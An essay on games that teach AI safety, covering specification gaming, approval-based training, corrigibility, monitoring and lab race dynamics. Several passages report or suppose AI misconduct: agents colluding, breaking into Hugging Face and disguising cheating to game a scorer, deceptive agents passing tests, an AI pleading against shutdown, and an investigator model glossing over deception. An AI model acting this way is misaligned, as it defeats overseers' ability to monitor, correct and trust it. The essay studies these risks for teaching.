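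Players have to agree on a plan, so they have to explain aloud why the AI should want a particular thing next. This makes an instrumental goal easier to notice than when one person clicks in silence. They may also notice that a smile is only a proxy for happiness. The release post, *The Treacherous Turn is finished*, recommends the game as a way to "red team" AI safety, or look for weaknesses from the attacker's side. It encourages people to write scenarios around the path to AGI, the safety strategy and the regulations they consider most likely. A group could therefore play twice with different goals, which *Universal Paperclips* doesn't allow, and see whether the first moves are the same.

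They would still rely on the game master, who decides what the humans notice and how they respond. If the players escape from the nursing home, this shows that the game master found their plan believable. The introductory scenario also rewards outlandish plans, which suits a first evening's play but makes the result less useful as a forecast.

### Where the goal comes from

In all three games, the goal is already set when play begins. The paperclip AI has its goal on the first button, the diarists have their order, and the AGI in the nursing home has its score. The thought experiment includes an earlier step, the programmers' mistake, which the player of *Universal Paperclips* never sees.

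The people who spread the thought experiment haven't agreed on what that mistake was. Many readers assumed that somebody had ordered an AI to make paperclips and got what they asked for, which researchers call an outer alignment failure. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has since said that the original lesson was an inner alignment failure, in which people give the AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to humans. He gave Wired a similar account in 2017, in which the makers lose control of the goal as the AI improves, and tiny molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips turn out to satisfy it best. An edit to LessWrong's wiki entry changed the name to "squiggle maximizer".

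Most players of Lantz's game will probably take away the first lesson, because the supervisors obviously run a paperclip business. That lesson is also the more comforting one, because if the order causes the trouble, people can avoid it by giving better orders.

The language models behind today's chatbots get their behaviour from several kinds of training rather than from a single order. Developers first train a network of adjustable numbers to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. They then train it further on examples of good answers, on ratings from people or other models, and on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes its tests. This further training changes the numbers so that outputs like the successful ones become more likely. Developers may also write a long description of how the model should behave, but they still have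 to train the model to follow it, and nobody can find the finished model's goal by reading a line of code.

A model that gives polite, accurate answers throughout training may have learned to be helpful, to please its raters, or to follow a set of habits that don't amount to a single goal. Each of these could earn the same ratings, and the difference might only show later, in a situation unlike any in training. Someone who plays the paperclip AI doesn't experience this uncertainty, because they know their goal from the first click. They may also see no sign of a single obsessive goal in a chatbot and conclude that the whole argument doesn't apply to it.

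In *Universal Paperclips*, goals change only through value drift, which appears as a line in a list of losses. The player can reduce the drift by trusting the probes less, but can't inspect a probe to find out what went wrong.

One could defend Lantz by saying that he set out to convey a thesis and never promised to explain how people train AI. Yudkowsky defended the thought experiment in the same way when he told Wired that nobody expects a paperclip factory to have the most advanced AI, and that the paperclips are there to express orthogonality. The thesis is only about which minds are possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy in practice, and he treats that as a separate problem.

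This seems fair to the game, but it is less helpful to a teacher who wants to use the game to explain why AI might be dangerous. Orthogonality removes one reason for comfort, the hope that a sufficiently clever AI would automatically be good. Pupils would also need a reason to think that developers could give an AI the wrong goal without noticing. A teacher could begin by asking the class who chose paperclips as the AI's goal, and how they gave the AI that goal.

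## What can a player learn by training or supervising an AI?

In some games, the player gives the AI the wrong goal. They write its orders, rate its answers or decide whether to leave it running, and afterwards they can often work out what they did wrong.

The simplest mistake is to leave something out. People do this in nearly every order they give, and it usually causes no trouble because the listener fills in the rest. Researchers call whatever defines an AI system's task its "specification", which may be an instruction, a score or a set of ratings. *Lifekeeper Diaries*, a post about the game with the 16 AI diarists, uses "specification gaming" for a system that satisfies the wording of its objective but misses the intention. For instance, the diarists' order to keep a human alive doesn't cover what to do when that human would rather live dangerously.

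In *AI Says*, leaving something out of an order kills the test subject. Bannier describes it as a rage game, a genre in which small mistakes lead to harsh failures. The game gives better grades for using fewer prompts and losing fewer test subjects, so players who know a chamber can try to clear it with one long order. That order can cover every hammer and spike, but the AI might interpret each added direction differently than the player intended. Players may therefore discover that adding detail doesn't always make an order safer. Bannier wrote a preview before the planned November launch, so it is too early to say whether players notice this.

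*Bot Colony* used a similar idea in 2014. According to its Steam listing, players talk to robots in their own words and come to realise "how literally machines process language". Machines have become much less literal since then. A current chatbot would usually guess that its user doesn't want anyone hurt, even if the instructions don't say so.

*AI Says* also shows the hammer to the player and not to the AI, whereas safety researchers mostly worry about systems that know something their supervisors don't. The hammer falls at once, so the player always finds out that the order was bad, but a company that trains an AI on a score may see the score rise for months while the outcome it wants gets worse.

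### Training by approval

In *The Alignment Game*, the player rewards or corrects an AI's responses to ethical scenarios instead of writing orders, and the AI's later responses shift accordingly. The game imitates reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the methods developers use to train chatbots.

*A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025) breaks the method into four steps. Developers start with a model that can already respond to requests and have it write two answers to the same prompt. A person picks the better answer, following the company's criteria. After collecting many of these choices, the developers train another model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the original model so that the reward model scores its answers as highly as possible.

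*DIY RLHF* explains that training from human feedback is attractive because nobody has to write a formula for a good answer or demonstrate one. Most people, for example, can recognise a funny joke without being able to write it. *DIY RLHF* is a tool that lets one person carry out the whole process from scratch, so it would suit a student who has played *The Alignment Game* and wants to see how the real process works.

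People who choose between a chatbot's answers train it indirectly. Their choices train a second model to predict which answers they will approve of, and the chatbot is then trained to produce answers that this model scores highly. This can go wrong even when the raters are careful. If both answers to a maths question are correct, a rater's choice can't teach the chatbot to be correct, and will instead teach it some other difference between the answers, such as brevity or a confident tone.

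*The Alignment Game* includes a note that real systems learn to predict what people will approve, but it focuses on whose values an AI should have. It suggests training the AI for a few scenarios, then imagining how somebody with completely different values would have trained it. Critique Gaming's *Good Morning, AI* raises the same question with higher stakes, since the player educates an AI that will govern Amsterdam in 2064. The question is serious, and pupils can discuss it without any technical knowledge, but it assumes that the AI will end up with the values of whoever trains it, which alignment researchers doubt.

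### Ninety points

An author could put that doubt into a very small game in which the player trains an AI to inspect bridges. In each of ten rounds, the AI produces two reports and the player rewards one. Report A mentions that two of the five sensors failed and that the estimate is therefore uncertain. Its real quality is 8 and its approval score is 6. Report B gives a clear, confident recommendation and leaves out the sensor failures. Its real quality is 4 and its approval score is 9. The screen shows only the running total for approval.

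| The player rewards | Approval shown on screen | Real quality |
|---|---|---|
| A every time | 60 | 80 |
| each report five times | 75 | 60 |
| B every time | 90 | 40 |

Each time the player rewards B instead of A, the final total on screen is 3 points higher and the bridges' real quality is 4 points lower. If the player rewards B in *b* rounds, the screen shows 60 + 3*b* and the real quality is 80 − 4*b*.

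If the game showed both totals from the start, the player would choose A ten times and learn little. If it never showed the quality total, the player would finish pleased with 90 points. The author should show the quality total once, after the tenth round, so that the player sees 40 appear next to their 90. By then the player has freely done what a company does when it trains on approval, and for the same reason.

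This only works if a careful reader of both reports could notice the missing sensors. The author should also include some rounds where the more popular report is the better one. Approval is often a useful guide, which is why people rely on it, and without such rounds a player who replays the game could win by always choosing the less popular report. On the second attempt, the reports are new and their quality is hidden again. A player who then looks for what each report leaves out has learned something that would be useful outside the game.

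So far the player has picked reports but hasn't changed the AI. The author could add that step by having the AI write the eleventh report by itself. If the player rewarded B in six rounds out of ten, the reward model has learned that B usually beats A. The last step of the training then pushes the AI toward whatever scores highest. Developers normally limit how far this step can move the model. Without a limit, the player's slight preference for B would lead the AI to write reports like B nearly every time, rather than the 60% of the time a player might expect.

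### Who holds the switch

In stories about supervision, the AI is already at work. In *AI Guardians*, the player's choices carry over from one career to the next, so a decision made as an engineer can alter what happens to the teacher. A tool called the Framework Builder lets the player write the moral rules for the company's AI and see their consequences. Players who finish all seven main routes get an extra ending that shows the combined effect of their decisions. Watson's design therefore lets players see how a mistake in one job can affect someone in another, as real software mistakes often do.

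The routes differ in how much a careful supervisor could find out. On the human resources route, the AI that screens job applications has hidden biases. A real recruiter who suspected this could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name and compare the results. The deceptive agent on the Safety Wrangler's route is harder to catch, because it may change its behavior in response to the investigation.

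*AI Guardians* also has a minigame for testing corrigibility. A corrigible AI lets people change its goals or switch it off. Adding an off switch isn't enough to make an AI corrigible. Suppose an AI earns 10 points for finishing its task and nothing if somebody switches it off first. It then has a reason to keep people away from the switch. If it also earns 10 points for being switched off, it has a reason to get itself switched off when the task is difficult, perhaps by alarming its supervisors. It is hard to write a scoring rule that makes an AI leave the decision to people.

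Wyattchou's *The City's Mind*, a short Twine prototype, centers its whole story on whether to switch off an AI. The player is the lead technician overseeing a city's central AI and the only person to notice that it has begun to question its orders and make its own decisions. They can try to control it, trust it or shut it down before it spreads out of reach. Wyattchou promises several endings and no clear right answers.

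Suppose that shutting down a sound AI does the city 1 unit of harm, and leaving a dangerous one running does 20. If *p* is the chance that the AI is dangerous, the technician should shut it down when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*. This happens when *p* is above 1/21, or just under 5%, so the technician should act on evidence that falls far short of proof. If hospitals and traffic lights have come to depend on the AI, so that shutting down a sound one causes 10 units of harm, the threshold rises to one in three. A story could show this by having the technician hesitate over the same evidence before and after the hospitals connect.

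If the off switch works, a technician can shut the AI down on a hunch, inspect it and restart it. In a choice-based game, the "shut down" link works because the author has written a passage behind it, so the scene tends to become a test of the player's nerve. The author also has to write in the AI's corrigibility, meaning whether it accepts correction and shutdown. For example, the AI could politely agree to shut down, and a few passages later the technician could notice that its electricity use hasn't fallen.

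A corrigible AI makes for a dull scene because it stops when the technician asks it to. Writers are more likely to create an AI that pleads for its life, and a kind player may spare it. The player might have good moral reasons, but a corrigible AI would not try to talk its supervisor out of a shutdown. The story would be more useful for teaching if a character pointed this out.

According to VGDB's *Last Call* entry, the player spends seven night shifts supervising ASHWOOD, an AI that handles emergency calls, and approves or rejects its recommendations by speaking into a microphone. When the player overrides ASHWOOD, they must rate the failure and log a reason. The more they correct it, the faster it learns, and by the seventh shift it has stopped asking for permission. ASHWOOD accepts every correction to its work and still ends up outside the player's control, so the player can learn that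 an AI may respond well to training without being corrigible.

### What the supervisor can't see

The bridge inspector learned the wrong thing because the player rewarded the wrong reports. An AI can also learn the wrong goal when all the feedback is correct.

Suppose the player trains a delivery robot and rewards it whenever a parcel reaches the right house. In every training round, the right house happens to be the only one on the street with a red door. The robot may have learned to find the address or to find red doors, and either would earn a perfect score. The difference would show on the first street where another house has a red door. More careful ratings wouldn't have helped, but a training round in which the right house had a blue door would have, if the player had thought to include one.

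This is awkward to write as interactive fiction, because the author, not training, makes the robot follow red doors. If the text keeps mentioning the doors, an alert player will spot the problem and feel clever, but real developers struggle because they don't have a short list of details to check. If the text never mentions the doors, the player will rightly say that they had no chance to spot the problem.

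A system that behaves well because it is being tested causes the same problem. Suppose the Safety Wrangler starts with a 10% suspicion that an agent is deceptive, and gives it ten tests that an honest agent would always pass. If a deceptive agent would recognise every test and behave well each time, ten passes should leave the suspicion at 10%. If it would recognise each test only nine times in ten and misbehave otherwise, it would pass all ten about 35% of the time, so ten passes should lower the suspicion to just under 4%. The final figure depends almost entirely on how often a deceptive agent recognises a test, which the Safety Wrangler doesn't know.

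Real supervisors are a little better off than this suggests. In a June progress report, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the most advanced models still reasoned in ordinary language when tasks were hard, so people who monitor that reasoning will probably catch a good deal. Monitoring systems at AI companies had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality, and agents could fool or disable them. An author can give the player extracts from the AI's reasoning, some of them reassuring and one or two odd. These would be fair clues of the kind a real auditor would have.

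When clues aren't enough, the author can avoid cheating in other ways, such as replaying the player's game at the end with the AI's hidden goal and reasoning beside each decision. The player can then see which tests the AI recognised and which reports it wrote to make a good impression. The replay explains the mechanism well, but it also encourages hindsight bias, because the signs look obvious once the player knows what they meant.

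To deal with the hindsight, the computer could toss a coin at the start of the game to decide whether the robot has learned addresses or red doors, and keep the result hidden. In a class of 30 pupils who all gave the same perfect feedback, about 15 would end up with a robot that works and the rest with one that doesn't. When they compared notes, they would see that nothing they did in training explains the difference. This is closer to the researchers' point than any twist, but it needs a group, because a pupil playing alone would only experience good or bad luck.

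Two players could also play the AI and its supervisor without a computer. One draws a secret card with the AI's goal on it and answers the supervisor's tests. The supervisor can't accuse the game's author of cheating, because the other player knew the goal and hid it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anyone writing stories about supervision can compare them with this incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The company had set the agents hacking exercises, some of which were unintentionally impossible. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and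 about 700 of them took part in the attack.

Stories about proxies anticipated the agents' motive rather well. Like a player collecting 90 points for bad bridge reports, the agents were working for the score. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise. But they thought an automated scorer would also check how they had got it, so they spent days looking for ways to make cheating look legitimate. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI wasn't checking how the agents got their answers.

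This is quite unlike *The City's Mind*, in which an AI starts to question its orders, and it also differs from the Safety Wrangler's problem. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and that most of their trickery was aimed at the scorer. This fits METR's June finding that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them or appear to finish them. At the time, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

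These games largely miss how many agents were involved. *The City's Mind*, *Last Call* and the Safety Wrangler's route each give the player one AI to watch, with one motive and one switch. At OpenAI, an agent passed its work to another with a larger budget, which then gave jobs to hundreds more. Some agents risked failing their own exercises so that the others could learn about the scorer. Shutting down any single agent would probably have changed very little.

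Prose fiction had come closer. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation*, one commenter drew a comparison with "The Terrarium", a story on the same site in which agents use emotional language to press others into sacrificing themselves. Another commenter wrote that people had predicted the broad pattern long ago, but had not expected agents to recruit others whose budgets were nearly spent.

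*The Hugging Face Incident*, a website about the attack, is close to a replay that reveals the hidden part. Its timeline runs from May to July, with counters for the agents' different projects and quotations from their reasoning. According to the site, at least twenty agents asked themselves whether they should take part, three considered warning humans, and none is known to have done so. The site's makers knew what to look for and could pick a few dozen lines out of an enormous quantity of text, which can make it hard to see how OpenAI missed this.

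The investigators had to supervise AIs themselves, because they relied on AI agents to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts. One of the models they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their admission that they weren't confident they would have noticed if the model had lied in its analysis. They didn't catch it lying, but in one case an agent summarised a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. A game can therefore realistically include an AI narrator that leaves things out, without making the narrator a villain.

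The report is also limited because it mostly covers a single week and OpenAI could remove confidential details. One comment on LessWrong disputes that a report made on these terms is independent, and another objects to the small team and the narrow scope. The investigators say that OpenAI withheld nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

A game could put the player in the investigators' place by offering 1,200 logs and time to read ten. If 12 of the agents are working together, a player who picks logs at random has roughly a one in ten chance of opening any of theirs, and that log may look harmless by itself. The player could then decide whether to let one of the agents summarise the remaining logs.

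## How do games about running an AI lab present the race to build powerful AI?

In games about running an AI lab, the player decides how much to spend on safety work, such as having investigators read logs. Most of these games are about the pressure to spend too little. Two labs each want to be first to build powerful AI, though both would prefer that everyone took their time over safety. A lab that takes its time while its rival hurries will probably come second, so both hurry and face a greater risk of disaster than if they had both taken their time.

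Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when no one means harm. The head of a lab may skip a few weeks of testing because they believe the rival would build something more dangerous, and the rival may believe the same. Human teams playing companies in Intelligence Rising generally end up racing too, according to Axios.

### What a lab gains by hurrying

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the claim mathematically. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, the AI has an 80% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

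A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between them. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Cutting safety slightly makes a team a little more likely to win, but also makes its win a little more dangerous. The team keeps cutting until the better chance of winning no longer outweighs the extra danger. If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, they all choose a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. *n* is the number of teams and *µ* is the highest capability a team can have. When *µ* is large, capability affects a team's chance of winning more than cutting safety does.

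With *µ* and *e* both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams settle on 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. If two teams halve their enmity, they both choose full safety, and the risk of disaster in the model falls to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that letting the two hostile teams see each other's capability raises the chance of disaster from 50% to about 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. A designer who shows the rival's progress on screen, perhaps only to add excitement, may therefore be choosing a more dangerous race.

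### One number decides the lesson

Most players would rather choose between "careful" and "fast" than pick a safety level between 0 and 1. A designer could give that choice to two equal labs. A lab would score 100 points for winning safely, 30 if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The risk of disaster is 10% if both labs are careful, 30% if one is fast, and 50% if both are. If the labs make the same choice, each wins half the time, but if only one is fast, it wins 80% of the time.

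If both labs are careful, the player can expect 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 30) = 58.5 points. The same calculation gives the other results, and the last column repeats it with the rival's safe win worth 60.

| Player | Rival | Player's points (rival's win worth 30) | Player's points (rival's win worth 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 58.5 | 72 |
| fast | careful | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| careful | fast | 30.8 | 47.6 |
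| fast | fast | 32.5 | 40 |

When the rival's win is worth 30 points, the player does better by going fast, whatever the rival does. Either way, going fast gains the player only 1.7 points and lowers the rival's score by 27.7. The rival faces the same choice, so both go fast and each finishes with 32.5 points instead of the 58.5 they would get if neither did.

When the rival's win is worth 60, the player does better by being careful, again whatever the rival does. The only change is that each lab minds losing less: what *Racing to the Precipice* calls enmity has fallen from 0.7 to 0.4. The technology is no safer than before, and the fast lab wins just as often.

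The best choice switches from speed to caution when the rival's win is worth about 35.5 points, so a designer who picked 30 without much thought could have picked 40 and taught the opposite lesson. Lowering a lone fast lab's chance of winning from 80% to 75%, with the rival's win still worth 30, also makes caution the better choice. Someone who plays either version several times will learn its lesson thoroughly and may think it applies to real AI companies.

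Many designers probably set the level of enmity without noticing. If a game shows the same "you lose" screen whether the rival wins safely or humanity dies out, the rival's win is worth 0 to the player and enmity is at its maximum. Racing then gains the player 11 points rather than 1.7. A designer who doesn't believe that a rival's success is as bad as extinction could write a separate ending for it, in which the player's company is smaller than the player hoped but everyone is alive.

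### What the player does

In *The Choice Before Us*, the player's small lab grows for a while before a rival appears. Nick Shapiro explains that players who build too slowly lose resources to the rival, but if they build too fast without alignment, everyone loses. Later, the player's actions can support or oppose a proposed AI safety framework. If it passes, the rival will probably cheat and get shut down. By then the world has begun to depend on the player's work in medicine, materials and climate, so the player still faces pressure to continue. The player wins by building limited "Tool AI".

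The framework is the most useful rule in the game for teaching, because it changes what a lab gains by racing. In the version of the payoff model where the rival's win is worth 30, a fine of 2 points would make both labs careful, as would a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 20 if the labs care only about their average result. Shapiro's rival usually gets caught, which is optimistic. If the rival sometimes escaped detection, players could find out how good the inspectors need to be.

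As the player's AI becomes more powerful, the interface may start to misbehave. Shapiro wanted misaligned AI to feel real and a little unsettling. This probably works, since the player relies on the interface for everything, though some players may mistake the glitches for a bug. The glitches also warn the player, which a deceptive AI would be careful not to do. One early player preferred the smaller surprise of realising that they had been unlocking the A, the G and the I separately and boosting each one to "level up". That seems a good way to learn how people could build AGI without quite deciding to.

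*AI Lab*, another incremental game, is an early demo. Its developer, mmilovanovic87, who claims to be a professor of AI with more than 50 publications, wants safety concepts to be "actual mechanics, not flavor text". The player manages computing power, trains models and tries to keep alignment from decaying. Building too fast without alignment makes revenue collapse, which is a milder punishment than extinction. It also changes the argument, because if unsafe AI loses money, a selfish company has a reason to be careful and the dilemma may disappear. The developer also promises rival labs that overtake slow builders, but these are due in the second phase, so for now the player is tempted to cut corners without anyone to race against.

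*Artificial Superintelligence* is a comedy that opens with the player's AI destroying the human race, then sends the player to other universes to try again as head of an AI company. According to Gamezebo's *Artificial Superintelligence Review*, the player swipes left or right to make each decision and has to balance four bars, which represent employees, investors, the government and the tech press. The game ends if any bar gets too low or too high. None of the bars represents safety, so a teacher could ask students who in a real company would complain if safety work stopped. The player can see how much a decision will move each bar but not in which direction. The reviewer found that some decisions had the opposite effect from the one they expected, and players who can't work out why will learn little about the groups the bars represent.

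The oldest of these games is a free modification, or mod, for the strategy game *Civilization V*, in which players lead a nation from ancient to modern times. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) released the mod in January 2018. Players can win by developing superintelligence, which replaces the usual scientific victory of sending a spaceship to Alpha Centauri. Every AI research centre in the world adds to a shared risk counter. If the counter reaches 800, a rogue superintelligence destroys humanity and everybody loses.

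Players can slow the counter by building safety centres. This problem differs from the two-lab race because one nation uses its own resources to build a centre that protects every nation. If eight nations each had one research centre that added a point per turn, the counter would fill in 100 turns. A nation that closed its centre would reduce its own chance of winning and delay the disaster by only 14 turns. Shahar Avin, who managed the project, calls investment in AI safety "in some sense altruistic" in The Verge's *An institute studying 'existential risk' has made a Civilization mod*. He was surprised by how hard it was to manage the risk when he was stuck between two aggressive neighbours, because the wars used up his resources.

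The reviewer in Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod* felt no such pressure. Their technology was so far ahead that they could ignore military AI, which adds a lot to the risk, and wait until they could build safety centres. They considered this a failure of the mod, made worse by the easy difficulty setting, but Armstrong and colleagues would predict it. In their model, when teams can see each other's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so a leader that is far enough ahead takes no risks.

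Mike Cook, the researcher behind a game-designing AI called Angelina, had a more basic objection. A MetaFilter thread, *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* (2018), quotes his complaint that the rogue AI always arrives unless players prevent it, when it should only be a possibility. He thought players would take this more seriously because Cambridge's name was on it. Avin told MIT Technology Review that he knew the mod could spread fear, but that players also see the tools they have for reducing the risk. His reply addresses the worry about hopelessness better than it addresses Cook's objection that the game treats the risk as certain.

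### Safety as a single number

*AI Lab* represents safety as a stock that decays. If a stock loses a tenth of its value each turn, the player has to add 8 points every turn to keep it at 80, for as long as the lab exists. The simplest alternative is a bar that the player can forget about once it is full. Decay seems more realistic for a company that keeps training its models, because it may learn little about this year's model from tests of last year's.

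In the *Civilization* mod, players have to research and build safety, and they can research AI long before they can start making it safe. The Rock Paper Shotgun reviewer recognised this delay as a point that safety advocates often make. During this uncomfortable period, players can't use money to make AI safer, as they can in a game that sells progress on a safety bar from the first turn.

All of these designs reduce safety to one quantity, which can hide a serious weakness. A lab might score 90 for guarding its computers, 90 for stopping misuse and 10 for understanding its models' goals. Its average is about 63, the same as a lab that scores 63 on all three. If one weakness is enough to cause a disaster, the first lab is much more dangerous, but a player who sees only the average can't tell them apart. Showing the lowest score as well would be an easy improvement.

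The player also knows the number exactly. The reviewer thought this was the mod's most misleading feature, because much of the real danger comes from not knowing when an AI could take over. They admitted that a game as long as *Civilization* wouldn't be much fun if it ended without warning.

A designer could compromise by choosing the limit at random between 400 and 1,200 points and telling the player only the range. At 400 points, the next 40 would carry a 5% chance of ending the game. For a player who had survived to 800, the next 40 would carry a 10% chance. The danger would grow without anything visibly going wrong, so players who disagreed about when to stop couldn't settle it by looking at the screen.

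### Does safety always cost speed?

In most of these games, safety competes with progress for money or time, as it often does in real life. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that making its research environments more secure had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

But customers also want an AI that does what they asked. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model that September, saying it wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. Those are safety problems, but they would also annoy paying customers. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes a later model that OpenAI says is more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and admit its limitations. It also scores higher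 on professional tasks and costs half as much per token, the unit of text AI companies charge for. These are the company's own measurements, but a game with a single slider between safety and capability couldn't represent a model that improves on both.

Capable models can also help with safety work. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, then fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found. More capable agents would presumably find more flaws, but they would also be better at escaping.

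Money also doesn't buy safety the way it buys an upgrade in an incremental game. OpenAI spent part of August hardening its research environments and expanding its monitoring. In September, a misconfiguration gave one of its models limited internet access. In October, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. A game could show this by making the first safety purchase an audit that lowers the displayed score from 80 to 60. The lab would be as safe as before, and the player would know more about it, but would probably feel cheated, as executives may when they are audited.

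A real improvement in safety can leave everyone in more danger. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer systems when developers are competing. The payoff model shows how a breakthrough might fail to do so. In the version where the rival's safe win is worth 60, both labs are careful and the risk of disaster is 10%. If a discovery then halves every risk, to 5%, 15% and 25%, the player facing a careful rival earns 78.2 points by being fast and 76 by being careful. Against a fast rival, the player earns 60 by being fast and 57.8 by being careful. Both labs therefore race, and the risk of disaster rises from 10% to 25%.

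Designers can reply that a game needs tension. Shapiro says his game is "optimized to be a game", and if safety had no downside, players would always choose it and have nothing to decide. This is a good reason to include some trade-off, but it doesn't have to be between safety and speed. The player could have enough money for two of five safety projects, without knowing which ones work. That would still be a hard decision, and one that safety researchers would recognise.

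### OpenAI's pauses

In these games, a lab that slows down usually falls behind. Players can compare this rule with OpenAI's two slowdowns in 2026.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for OpenAI's latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs continued, and the largest planned ones stayed on hold. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

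The September misconfiguration led to another pause. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October with extra safeguards and no internet access for frontier models in training. Hale (2026) reported on 29 September, in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, that the company had also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

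OpenAI's experience seems to show that a lab can stop for a couple of weeks, cancel a release and still be near the front of the race two months later. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

That is weaker evidence against the race than it looks. The pauses were short, and nobody outside the company can say how much further ahead it would have been without them. A lab that stopped for a year might do much worse. OpenAI's agents had also already broken into other companies' systems, which gave it a reason to stop that players of these games usually lack. Even then, OpenAI was still thinking about its competitors. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's chief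 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, speaks of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to make progress and to prepare for similar developments outside the company.

OpenAI's written rules also give it less freedom to choose whether to slow down than a player has in a game. They call for a halt to further development of any model that reaches the "Critical" level of hacking ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But a halt applies to particular models. Terra is at the Critical level, and OpenAI released it with the protections it had built for an earlier Astra, about a month after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. A player with one speed setting for the whole lab can't cancel one model and release another.

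A designer could make pauses more realistic by measuring the lab's lead over its rival in weeks. A lab that is six weeks ahead can stop for two and still be four weeks ahead, but one that is only a week ahead would lose its lead. The player would then have to estimate the lead from press releases and rumours before deciding whether to pause.

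## What does a facilitated group role-play teach that a scripted game does not?

In a scripted game about running an AI lab, the author has already written what happens when a player cancels a model. In a facilitated role-play, the player announces what the lab will do, and a facilitator then works out the consequences. Players can therefore try things nobody planned for, such as leaking a rival's test results or asking the Pope to mediate.

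An author couldn't write a separate response to every combination of actions that players might choose. If four teams each pick two actions a turn from a list of only ten, each team has 45 possible pairs, which makes 45⁴, or about 4.1 million, combinations on the first turn. A scripted game has to treat most of these the same way, whereas a facilitator only has to respond to the combination the teams choose.

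Wargame designers call this work adjudication. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, describe several ways to do it. The facilitator can rule on each action alone, or use tables to compare the resources behind it. If players might doubt the facilitator's fairness, separate referees can rule instead. Intelligence Rising, the game they write about, combines a facilitator's judgement with dice.

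### From a conversation to a board

The idea began in July 2017, when CSER's Shahar Avin visited Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and took part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI, which CSER says "did not end well". Over the next two years, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher kept running and changing the exercise. Players picked their own roles and could attempt anything, so the results depended heavily on how the facilitator thought the world worked.

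*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each. One game ended in the year 2035, by which time someone had built AGI and sources were between 25% and 75% confident that it was safe. Unemployment was 17.1%, most people were content thanks to social services such as a basic income, and China was preparing to found a small city on Mars.

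Free-form games are hard to compare and need an expert to run them. At a five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019, the designers and some new collaborators turned the exercise into a tabletop game with a common structure. Each player now joins one of four teams, which represent two states and two technology companies. In *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for players, the teams are the United States, China, Google's parent company Alphabet and the Chinese company Tencent.

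Each team has a budget and three kinds of power: hard power for military action, soft power for influence, and cyber power for hacking and defending against it. The game also has a technology tree, a diagram of which discoveries depend on which others. A team wins if it safely develops a transformative technology such as AGI, or if one of its four resources stays three points ahead of the next highest for a full turn. Every team loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team develops a transformative technology without enough safety work.

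A session usually takes about four hours. Each round represents two years, and a game often covers 10 to 14.

### One turn

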